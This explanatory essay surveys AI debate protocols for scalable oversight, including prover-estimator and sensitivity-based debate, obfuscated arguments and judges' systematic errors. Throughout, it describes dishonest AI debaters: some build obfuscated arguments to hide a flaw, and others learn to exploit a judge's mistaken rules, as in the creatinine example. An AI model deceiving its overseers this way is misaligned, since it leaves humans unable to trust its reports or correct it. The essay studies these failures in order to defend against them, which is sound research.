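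A looser rule causes the opposite error. Suppose the rule lets a debater recommend any drug that beat a placebo in a randomised trial of at least 300 people with the same illness. Alice's step satisfies this rule, so Bob cannot object to it, even though he may be right about the dose.

Nobody can list every exception to steps like this one, which usually hold but not always. The designer could add exceptions for kidney disease, pregnancy, allergies and dangerous combinations of medicines, but training would reward debaters for finding cases the list misses. Fixed rules therefore work well for arithmetic, program steps and formal proofs, but poorly for most advice.

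### The step as a claim

The OpenAI rules follow another design, in which a debater can dispute an inference step as they would a sub-claim, so the next round can be about that step.

In the drug case, the second round would be about whether the trial's result holds for this patient. Alice argues that it does, with two new claims, that the drug acts the same way at 80 and that the patient's kidneys are healthy. Bob disputes the claim about the kidneys. In the third round, Alice cites a blood test, and Bob objects that it is four years old. The judge can then settle a dispute that began with an inference by checking the date on the laboratory report.

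The dissenting reading of Carroll explains why Alice has to offer new support. If she only adds the premise "if the drug works under 65, it works for this patient", she just restates the step that Bob disputes.

The depth limit ends the questioning here, but a debater who argued like Carroll's Tortoise would probably lose well before reaching it. The Tortoise can refuse an inference forever because it loses nothing by refusing. Suppose Bob grants that the drug is safe and effective for every 80-year-old patient with healthy kidneys, and that this patient is 80 and has healthy kidneys, but denies that it follows that the drug is safe and effective for her. When Alice challenges the denial, the whole debate depends on a step that almost any judge can follow, and Bob is wrong about that step.

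This design can still exclude a valid objection that needs more rounds than remain. If Bob raises his point about kidneys when the depth limit has reached zero, the judge has to decide without seeing the blood test. If Bob disputes the step, he also has to drop any dispute about the sub-claims, since only one challenge continues.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe how objections to a link can use up a debate. In their simplified model of debate, each move reveals one true fact, and the judge can take in only a fixed number of facts. The dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem that seems to ruin the honest debater's case. The honest debater then has to use a move to reveal an equally unlikely fact that fixes the problem. In a worse version, one problem takes several moves to fix.

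Bob might point out, for example, that the patient's records list a medicine that is dangerous to combine with the drug. Alice may need one move to show that the patient stopped taking it, another to show that it has left the patient's body, and a third to show that nobody has prescribed a substitute. Bob's fact was true and relevant, so the judge couldn't have dismissed it as a Tortoise's question. If the debate ends after Alice's second move, she loses even though a third would have completed her answer.

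### A second debate about fairness

Some faults are hard to express as an objection to a claim or a step. Suppose Alice described the trial only as "a trial of 400 patients" and left Bob to discover the age limit. Her description was true, so Bob's complaint is that she presented the evidence misleadingly.

Kovařík and Carey mention a separate "meta-debate" on whether a debater is arguing fairly as one possible remedy for stalling, manipulation, collusion and selective evidence. They warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question. In the drug case, a judge deciding whether Alice was unfair has to work out whether she knew that the age limit mattered, whether she ran out of characters, and whether a reasonable reader would have assumed that the trial included older people. It may be easier to establish whether the patient's kidneys can clear the drug.

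The judge may also rule on whether Alice argued fairly instead of whether she is right about the drug. She could have hidden the age limit and still be right. If a debater loses the whole debate for arguing unfairly, the judge may reject good advice as a punishment.

A meta-debate doesn't by itself stop the regress. Bob can complain that Alice argued unfairly in the debate about fairness, and ask for a third debate about the second. The designer has to forbid this or limit the number of levels. If only one meta-debate is allowed, a debater can cheat in it without being challenged, and the side with the honest complaint can lose as a result.

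Kovařík and Carey also mention researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to measure how much a discussion improves people's ability to pass exams on the subject. A protocol could use a similar test as an easier check on conduct. After the debate, somebody asks the judge whether the trial included anyone over 65. If the judge says yes, the debate has misled the judge on a point that matters, and nobody has to establish what Alice intended. Whoever asks the question must already know what the judge should have learned, so this check would work better in experiments than in training on unfamiliar problems.

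For most subjects, then, treating the step as a claim seems the best default. It can do much of what the other two designs do, because Bob can also raise the hidden age limit as an ordinary objection to the step. A fixed rule takes less work wherever a computer can check it, and a fairness debate is worth the effort only for conduct that no objection to a step would expose.

### When the judge's own rule is wrong

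Suppose the blood test Alice cites is recent and normal. The test measures creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. A high reading is a sign of poor kidney function. But the patient is very thin, and a person with little muscle produces little creatinine, so her reading can look normal even if her kidneys are failing. Bob points this out, but the judge has always taken a normal reading to mean healthy kidneys and rules against him.

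None of the three designs helps if the judge hears Bob's explanation and still gets the step wrong. A fixed rule would probably contain the same mistake, since the same kind of person would have written it. If the step is a claim, the debate ends at a leaf claim, which the judge decides by the mistaken rule. A fairness debate has the same problem because it has the same judge. Asking several judges would average out random errors, but it wouldn't help if they all learned the same mistaken rule.

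A judge can also go wrong by reasoning perfectly from a bad assumption. Kovařík and Carey give an abstract example that can be illustrated with a lamp controlled by six switches. Flipping any switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, and the lamp is off when an even number of switches are up. The judge assumes that each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but all six are up. The debaters truthfully reveal the switches' positions one at a time, and the judge never revises the 1% assumption for the rest.

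| Switches revealed | Judge's belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% sure the lamp is off |
| 1 | 95% sure it is on |
| 2 | 96% sure it is off |
| 3 | 97% sure it is on |
| 4 | 98% sure it is off |
| 5 | 99% sure it is on |
| 6 | Certain it is off |

The judge changes sides with every switch and grows more confident each time. Each step is correct given the assumption, so an objection to any of them would fail. The valid objection is that switches in this building are usually up, but a protocol that allows objections only to the debaters' statements excludes it.

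There is some evidence that mistakes shared by many judges matter in practice. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple protocols seemed to help people check AI models' answers. They report that the good results were probably due in part to people knowing things the models didn't. As models improve, that advantage shrinks, and the protocol alone has to compensate for the judges' biases.

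Training can make a rare mistake common. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that when AI agents do research on AI safety, optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Similarly, if a debater wins once because a thin patient's creatinine test was misread, training rewards the win, and the debater will look for other thin patients whose tests could be misread the same way.

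### Why the theory treats the judge as a black box

Irving and Marshall argued in 2025 that theorems about debate are useful for AI safety only if they "relativise", meaning that they remain true when everyone involved can query a black box, such as human judgment. A protocol can use a person's judgment of whether a study has a clear flaw, but it can't express that judgment as a formula.

The requirement rules out some powerful results. One is a theorem that a single prover, without an opponent, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes *xy*, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The verifier then tests the formulas with numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, if *x* is 3 and *y* is 7, "x or y" is 1 − (−2)(−6), or −11. (The actual proof uses a finite number system,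 but the idea is the same.) A prover who has lied about the formula will almost certainly get such a value wrong.

Now suppose *x* is a person's answer to "Does this study have a clear flaw?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Nobody can say what the answer would be if *x* were 3, so the verifier can't carry out the test.

Two competing debaters solve this problem. One points to the disputed step, and the verifier asks the person an ordinary question about it. Debate therefore reaches PSPACE with or without a black box. To reach NEXP with a black box, the debaters must also be able to question saved copies of each other. If a step rests on human judgment, the known algebraic checks can't replace an opponent who objects to it.

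Irving and Marshall call this a heuristic. A theorem that relativises may still be useless in practice, for example because it ignores the limits of the AI systems. Other techniques may work if the checker is stronger than a person.

Their account also covers even more powerful protocols, in which debaters commit to tables of unlimited size. A reader asked whether a dishonest debater could use these to keep the verifier busy forever. Irving replied that the verifier's work never exceeds a fixed polynomial in the length of the question, because the debaters do the unlimited work beforehand.

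These theorems hold for any black box, including one that gives wrong answers. They guarantee that a debate with optimal play reaches the answer the judge's opinions imply, but the designer has to ensure separately that this answer is a good one. For example, if the judge misreads the creatinine tests of thin patients, the debate will reach the conclusion that follows from the misreading.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

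*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for the weakness. Irving notes that the weakness appears in both Anthropic's research agenda and the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues. He assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

In his protocol, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which answers are wrong, up to a fraction ε of the total.

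Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark 100. In the drug case, he marks the 60 questions about the kidneys of thin patients over 75. The judge's mistaken rule no longer decides the debate, and Alice has to support her recommendation another way. If she has an argument that rests on the majority answer to 1,000 equally important questions, and 700 of the answers favour her, Bob can reverse at most 100, which leaves her with at least 600, still a majority.

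Most advice about one patient rests on fewer than a thousand questions. If the patient's kidneys are healthy and a blood test is the only proof, Bob can mark the question about the test and block a correct recommendation. The protocol rejects more true claims in order to reduce the risk of accepting a false one.

How many questions Bob can mark also depends on which questions count towards the total. Irving considers both the questions people normally face and those that trained debaters bring to the judge, and warns that the two may be very different. Questions about thin, elderly patients might make up 0.6% of a doctor's ordinary work, but 90% of the questions at the end of debates if debaters have learned to exploit them. Bob can mark all of them if his 1% is counted over ordinary work, but only about one in ninety if it is counted over the ends of debates. The designer can observe what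 trained debaters ask, but may not know the ordinary distribution. Under either count, the limit on the judge's errors remains an assumption.

Bob can't list every possible question, so Irving borrows the idea of saved copies from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the system restores Cliff and asks whether to reject the judge's answer. It also tries Cliff on a random sample of ordinary questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. With ε at 1%, he should reject no more than about 10 in a sample of 1,000. But this only works if Cliff has worked out all of Bob's objections before the debate begins. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but isn't sure how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question.

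In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare the judge's answers with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers. Failing that, he would raise ε until the protocol stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing". This method sets ε by how high it can go while the protocol stays useful, which may be less than safety requires.

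Dai's other point is more damaging. Suppose the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob can mark every question that bears on that program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer without the judge, even though the judge never makes a mistake.

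The same trick works in medicine, since the questions about one patient are a tiny fraction of the questions about all patients. Irving's version saves the copy after the question is known. If Bob instead had to choose before learning who the patient was, he could mark a kind of patient but not this one. Cliff would also have even more to work out in advance if he didn't know the question.

### Arguments that don't divide into steps

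All of these designs assume that an argument consists of claims and steps that a debater can point to. Scott Alexander disputed that assumption in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about why he turns down grant applications for software that maps arguments. He thinks that almost no real argument has the form they assume.

Alexander's example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether lockdowns were bad. That depends on how large the harm was, what the benefits were, and how to compare them, and someone who objects to lockdowns on civil rights grounds may consider the comparison irrelevant. Alexander adds that disagreements rarely depend on a false fact, and that when one is disproved, people usually carry on with other arguments. He once took part in a panel on why people disagree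 about the risks of AI, and the closest it came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for very rapid progress, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly.

The Society Library, a nonprofit that builds argument maps, replied in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that the long series of further questions about lockdowns is the map. It had the AI model Claude rewrite the piece in Alexander's style. The Society Library's maps use more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable". Its map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, and took about 8,000 hours of work.

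Nobody could judge a debate by reading all of that, which would take nearly 100 hours at one minute per item. But a debate doesn't need to cover the whole map, because the opponent chooses which parts to examine. Under the OpenAI rules, six rounds with up to four claims from each side come to at most 48 claims. Debate also makes it harder for a debater to abandon a false factual claim and carry on, since defending one can lose the whole debate.

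This answers the complaint about size, but not the one about weighing. The Society Library concedes that disagreements are often about how to frame a question and how to weigh different kinds of evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the drug raises the patient's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points and her chance of a bad fall by 5. If they disagree about which matters more, they can ask the patient. But if they disagree about whether to trust a large trial in younger people or a dozen reports from doctors who treated older ones, they may accept every fact about both, and splitting the dispute further doesn't make it smaller. The judge has to weigh the evidence as a whole, which is where a shared bias does the most harm.

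Overlapping evidence causes a related problem. Suppose Alice cites five studies, each of which doubles the odds that the drug is safe at 80. If the studies are independent, they raise even odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If all five analysed the same group of patients, they count as one study, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Bob can't object to any of the five, because each is accurate, so he needs to be able to object to how Alice combined them.

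Debaters can easily show a judge how much to discount overlapping studies when the overlap is complete. They may have no way to do so when hundreds of studies share only some of their patients, methods or authors. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may fail on such tasks because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

A commenter in *Cat belling problems* argues that a judge chosen by an AI company is unlikely to settle when advanced AI will arrive, since people in the effective altruism movement have argued about it for years without settling it. The commenter is probably right if the judge has to give a yes-or-no verdict. Alexander suggests that a claim like "this lockdown is a bad idea" should come with a probability, and a protocol could require one from the start. If Alice had claimed that the drug was 70% likely to suit the patient, Bob's objection about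 kidneys would only have needed to show that 70% was too high.

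## Ending a dispute when neither debater can find the flaw

An objection has to identify a specific flaw, such as a false sub-claim or a weak inference step. Sometimes an honest debater knows that its opponent's argument is wrong but can't find the flaw, and the opponent may not know where it is either. Researchers call such arguments "obfuscated arguments". Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in the physics debates.

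One physics question was which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But a dishonest debater could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, by which a fluid's pressure at a given height is lower where it flows faster. That seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, which should make its water squirt further. According to the *Writeup*, Barnes was pretty sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler, but would then have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

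Mathematics has cleaner examples. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. The calculation proves this without finding the factors 3 and 5. More refined tests work on numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers, and RSA encryption relies on this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest debater who claims that such a number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and know that this is false, but neither can say which range contains one.

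A debater can construct such an argument for any false claim. Suppose the claim is that a museum opens on Mondays, and neither debater knows whether its café does. The dishonest debater makes two sub-claims:

- Y: If the café opens on Mondays, the museum does too.
- Z: If Y is true, the museum opens on Mondays.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Y is false if the café opens on Mondays and Z is false if it doesn't, so exactly one of them is false, and identifying it requires knowing whether the café opens on Mondays. The debater can defend Y and Z in the same way, using other unknown facts, and after ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Real debaters would choose less artificial statements. The OpenAI team thought it could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question it was studying.

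### How halving loses the errors

An honest debater that can't locate an error has to guess which half of the argument to attack. The *Writeup* shows what happens then with a counting problem, pictured here with trees. Both debaters know from an old survey that a forest contains 51,200 trees. They can count a plot of 100 trees exactly but can only estimate the number in a larger area. The dishonest debater claims there are 51,216.

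The debater divides the forest in two and estimates 25,501 trees in the north and 25,701 in the south. These add up to 51,202, 14 fewer than the total it claimed, so it adds seven to each and claims 25,508 and 25,708. The true numbers are 25,500 and 25,700, so each claim is eight too high, but no estimate is precise enough to reveal the error.

If the dishonest debater keeps spreading the surplus evenly, the disputed area has eight trees too many after one round, then four, two and one. The honest debater can't choose badly in these four rounds because both halves are always wrong. Once the surplus is a single tree, only one half can contain it, so each guess from then on has a one in two chance of picking a half with a correct count, where the dishonest debater can tell the truth until it wins.

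Narrowing 51,200 trees to a plot of 100 takes nine rounds, so the honest debater has to guess five times. Its chance of reaching a false count is 1 in 32. In a forest of about 52 million trees, it would have to guess fifteen times, and the chance would be 1 in 32,768.

In general, random halving uses up *k* errors after about log₂(*k*) rounds, so doubling the size of the lie gives the honest debater only one more safe round. A surplus of 1,024 trees would last ten rounds, which is enough for the small forest but not for the large one.

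### Who should win an unresolved dispute

When a debater says an argument contains a mistake but can't locate it, the judge still has to reach a decision. Under the OpenAI rules, the judge assumes an argument is correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater therefore wins with any obfuscated argument, even if its opponent is sure the conclusion is false.

The opposite rule would reject any argument that the opponent doubts. Suppose an honest debater defends a true claim with 1,024 correct steps, and its opponent says that one of them is probably wrong but would take too long to find. Nobody can disprove this without checking every step, so the opponent wins. It can use the same objection against any long argument without understanding the subject. Calling the dispute a draw would let both kinds of debater stall.

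Spot checks don't help much either, because finding a few correct steps doesn't tell the judge whether the argument is correct or obfuscated. If an obfuscated argument has one false step among 1,024, the judge would have to check 973 randomly chosen steps to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is hardly less work than checking them all.

A judge may be able to recognise some obfuscated arguments by their form. For example, a claim that a number has no factor in any of a thousand ranges looks suspicious next to a short proof that the number isn't prime. But honest arguments can also be long and fragile, because an expert who relies on experience has to replace each shortcut with steps a layperson can follow. Even experts can't always tell by looking whether an argument is sound, and mathematicians have believed faulty proofs for years.

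Debaters don't need recursion if the whole argument is short enough to write down, as in doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider giving up recursion a significant sacrifice, because a debater would have to document every part of a large program in advance, even the parts nobody disputes.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another solution in 2025. The debater who attacks the argument doesn't have to find the flaw, but does have to put numbers on its doubts, and it loses points if the numbers are wrong. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The protocol works as follows:

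1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, using an agreed aggregator.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. These imply a new probability for the original claim, and Alice gains points if it differs from his earlier one in the direction she predicted. She loses points if it differs in the other direction.
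5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides a leaf claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between this verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's first probability. Bob's score is always the negative of hers. The possible rewards grow by a constant factor ρ each round, so that the penalty for being caught late exceeds any earlier gain.

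Suppose Alice claims that a parcel will arrive by Thursday because it left the warehouse on Tuesday and delivery takes two days. The aggregator requires both sub-claims to be true, and both are. The debate has one split and ρ is 2, so the three rewards are worth at most 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If Bob is honest, he says 100% throughout. If he wants to cast doubt, he gives Alice's claim a 20% chance. He can then stand by this figure by giving each sub-claim a 60% chance and both together a 20% chance, or he can abandon it and admit that both are true.

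| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Reward for inconsistency | Reward from the judge's verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20%, then 60% for each sub-claim | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 20%, then 100% for each sub-claim | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |

Bob gains 0.20 at the start by expressing unfounded doubt, but he loses 0.40 later as a result. Alice only has to know that his estimates are too low.

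Now suppose the parcel won't arrive by Thursday. One sub-claim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says there is no chance that the claim is true. He gives each sub-claim a 50% chance, but says they can't both be true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the first two rewards. In the last round she has to guess whether 50% is too high or too low for the sub-claim she picks, and on average she gains nothing there either. An honest Alice would have received at least 0.25.

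This is why Bob has to estimate how likely each combination of sub-claims is. If he gave each sub-claim an independent 50% chance, there would be a 25% chance that both were true, which contradicts his claim that the parcel can't arrive. Alice would gain an average of 0.125 by pointing this out. Estimating combinations also lets Bob account for overlapping evidence, for example by saying that two studies of the same patients are probably either both right or both wrong.

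The protocol therefore rejects an obfuscated argument by default. An honest Alice can overcome Bob's doubts because she knows which of his estimates are wrong, but a dishonest Alice can't if she doesn't know where her own error is.

### Stability, and what the theorem guarantees

Bob can try to defeat a true claim by doubting each step of Alice's argument only slightly. If the argument has 100 steps that must all be right, he can insist that exactly one is false. This lets him give each step a 99% chance of being right while saying that the whole argument is certainly wrong. Alice can then gain only about 0.01 from the judge's verdict on any one step.

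To rule this out, the protocol needs stable arguments. Suppose each of Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims is off by at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability of getting the wrong answer to the main claim is then at most ρ × ε, whatever combination of errors Bob imagines. For an argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. For the earlier example in which two thirds of the papers support a claim, ρ is only 4, which matches Bob's one in four chance of picking a misreported paper.

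Code review is a more practical example. A reviewer may not be able to find a bug in a large change to a program but can often say where bugs are likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the programmer then provide enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if the reviewer is unsure about each test on its own.

The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable in every round, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of splits. Second, for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Only the first part requires stability, so an honest Alice may lose if her argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

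The first version of the proof mistakenly defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one sub-claim given the others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

The guarantee requires training to reach a point where Alice can't do noticeably better, given that Bob always finds a nearly perfect reply. Suppose ρ is 4, a debate has three splits, and the designer wants Alice to be right on more than 95% of questions. For the theorem to apply, solvability and stability must each fail on at most one question in 25,600. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/256, but a single debate can change her score by much more, so training would need many debates to detect a difference that small.

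Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims *q*, because he has to consider 2^*q* combinations. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so nobody could use this form of the protocol to split a claim into 99 papers.

The theorem proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train him. The proof uses a procedure that starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely, then adjusts his estimates repeatedly until Alice has no test that can tell them from the truth. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed, but each one requires knowing the truth, so nobody can carry out the procedure. Ordinary training would have to find this Bob instead.

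Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes wrote in the comments that the technical work had impressed her but shouldn't change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

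### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as both prover and estimator, which they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. Both models started as copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They debated questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages often several thousand words long. The judge was a much stronger model, which checked each leaf claim several times and took a majority vote.

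Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. After every iteration, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the judge's answer (1 for true, 0 for false). They trained the prover with reinforcement learning but updated it only every fifth iteration, so that the estimator had time to adapt to it.

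Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated almost as much as it did for untrained models. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate, the 3-billion-parameter prover offered sub-claims that had little to do with the claim above them, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

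Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to find a strategy that is best in theory. That is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts would fail at any recursive protocol, and even their largest model was far weaker than the systems debate is meant to supervise. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but they list small models and shallow debates among their study's limitations.

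The experiment also departed from the original protocol by training the estimator on the stronger model's verdicts on individual sub-claims. In the original protocol, Bob's only outside feedback is one verdict on a leaf claim, because the protocol is meant to supervise arguments whose sub-claims nobody can check. The estimator therefore failed to learn even with more feedback than the original provides.

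Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments. They recommend first making the leaf verdicts reliable and training the estimator separately on well-formed sub-claims. They would introduce arguments with hidden flaws only once joint training works.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol in which Bob no longer estimates probabilities. In each round, he either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her sub-claims at random for the next round.

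1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into her answer to the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher probability for those that matter more, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.
4. After *d* rounds, the judge decides the remaining leaf claim.

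The measure of sensitivity is "fractional block sensitivity", which comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Call a set of sub-claims critical if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Now give every critical set *B* a weight *w_B* of zero or more, and make the total weight as large as possible without letting the sets that contain any one sub-claim weigh more than 1 together:

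maximise Σ *w_B* over all critical sets *B*,

subject to Σ *w_B* ≤ 1 over the critical sets that contain sub-claim *i*, for every *i*.

The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity, which roughly counts the separate ways to overturn the conclusion. If an argument has 100 steps and all of them must be right, each step is a critical set by itself, so the sensitivity is 100.

A second calculation gives the same number. It assigns each sub-claim *i* a weight *t_i* of zero or more, making the sum of all the weights as small as possible while keeping the total weight of every critical set at 1 or more. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

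Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and the aggregator is a majority vote. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong for her to lose the majority, since that would leave 49. Any 17 supporting papers therefore form a critical set, and giving each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 satisfies the condition. These weights sum to 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim is false, Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a misreported paper. With more papers, the sensitivity gets closer to 4.

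If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one wrong paper would overturn the majority. Each of the 50 is a critical set with a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob might have only a 2% chance of picking a misreported paper, but he doesn't need to find one if the limit is 4, because Alice loses for exceeding it.

The table below shows the effect of different majorities. Its last column assumes that a dishonest Alice can repeat an equally narrow argument for three rounds.

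| Papers in support, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Bob's lowest chance of picking an error | Debates needed to catch a lie with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 22 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 174 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | about 2,300 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | about 374,000 |

With a limit of 4, the smallest majority that passes is 66.

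If Alice's answer to the current claim is false, correcting all her wrong answers to the sub-claims would change the conclusion, so these wrong answers form a critical set. Their weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After *d* rounds, he has caught Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

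With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, Bob has a 1/64 chance of catching her in a single debate. He needs about 190 debates for a 95% chance of catching her at least once, and each debate ends in one human judgment. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the complete argument has 99³, or 970,299, leaf claims.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers. He can do this without knowing where the error is or having any idea which papers are unreliable. The guarantee also covers every individual question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which probably makes honesty easier to learn.

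A single debate is weak evidence because a dishonest Alice may win 63 debates out of 64. Even a loss doesn't prove that she lied, unless the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge gets 1% of leaf claims wrong at random, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Bob would then have to estimate her loss rate, which is about 1% if she is honest and 2.5% if she is lying. Telling these rates apart reliably would take roughly 800 debates.

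### Why Bob can't do much better

The same paper proves a lower bound on the number of human judgments. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. However a checker distributes its questions among the leaf claims, some set of these claims would overturn the conclusion if wrong but receives at most 1/ρ^*d* of the questions. If the error is in that set, the checker will probably miss it.

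A checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* judgments to be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not the argument contains such an error. For a sensitivity ρ of 4 and *d* = 3 rounds, that is 58 judgments, compared with about 190 for the protocol. This minimum holds even if Bob is honest, sees the whole argument beforehand and can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers.

It assumes that the leaf claims are all different questions, since otherwise one judgment could settle many of them. It also assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf claim is to ask. Theorems about debate usually make this second assumption because nobody can write down the rules by which people judge.

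Real debaters may know more than the second assumption allows. An experienced reviewer can often guess which of 66 papers is unreliable from its sample size or journal, and a trained Bob could probably do the same. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions using Bob's own abilities as a possible way around the limit, but doesn't explain how. Good guesses would help Bob against ordinary mistakes, but less against an Alice who has learned to put her errors where he doesn't expect them.

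### Valid arguments that fail the test

A long mathematical proof can be valid even though one wrong step would ruin it. If it has 1,000 steps, its sensitivity is 1,000. Alice can lower the sensitivity of each round, ρ, to 10 by splitting the proof into ten parts, each part into ten sections and each section into ten steps. But after these three rounds, Bob's chance of finding a single wrong step is still 1/10³, or 1 in 1,000. The designer therefore has to limit ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds, because a limit on ρ alone would still let Alice split a long proof this way. If ρ is at most 4 and there are three rounds, the proof can have at most 64 steps.

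A second proof of the same claim doesn't help either. Suppose Alice gives two independent proofs of 100 steps each, either of which would be enough. If she is dishonest, she needs a false step in each, so 2 of the 200 steps are false and Bob's chance of picking one is still 1%.

Narrow majorities can also be valid evidence. If a committee votes 50 to 49 and the record shows how each member voted, nobody doubts the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many vague judgments. That is a good reason to reject an argument that relies on a majority of 50 out of 99 papers when each paper needs an expert's opinion, but it doesn't apply to 99 recorded votes.

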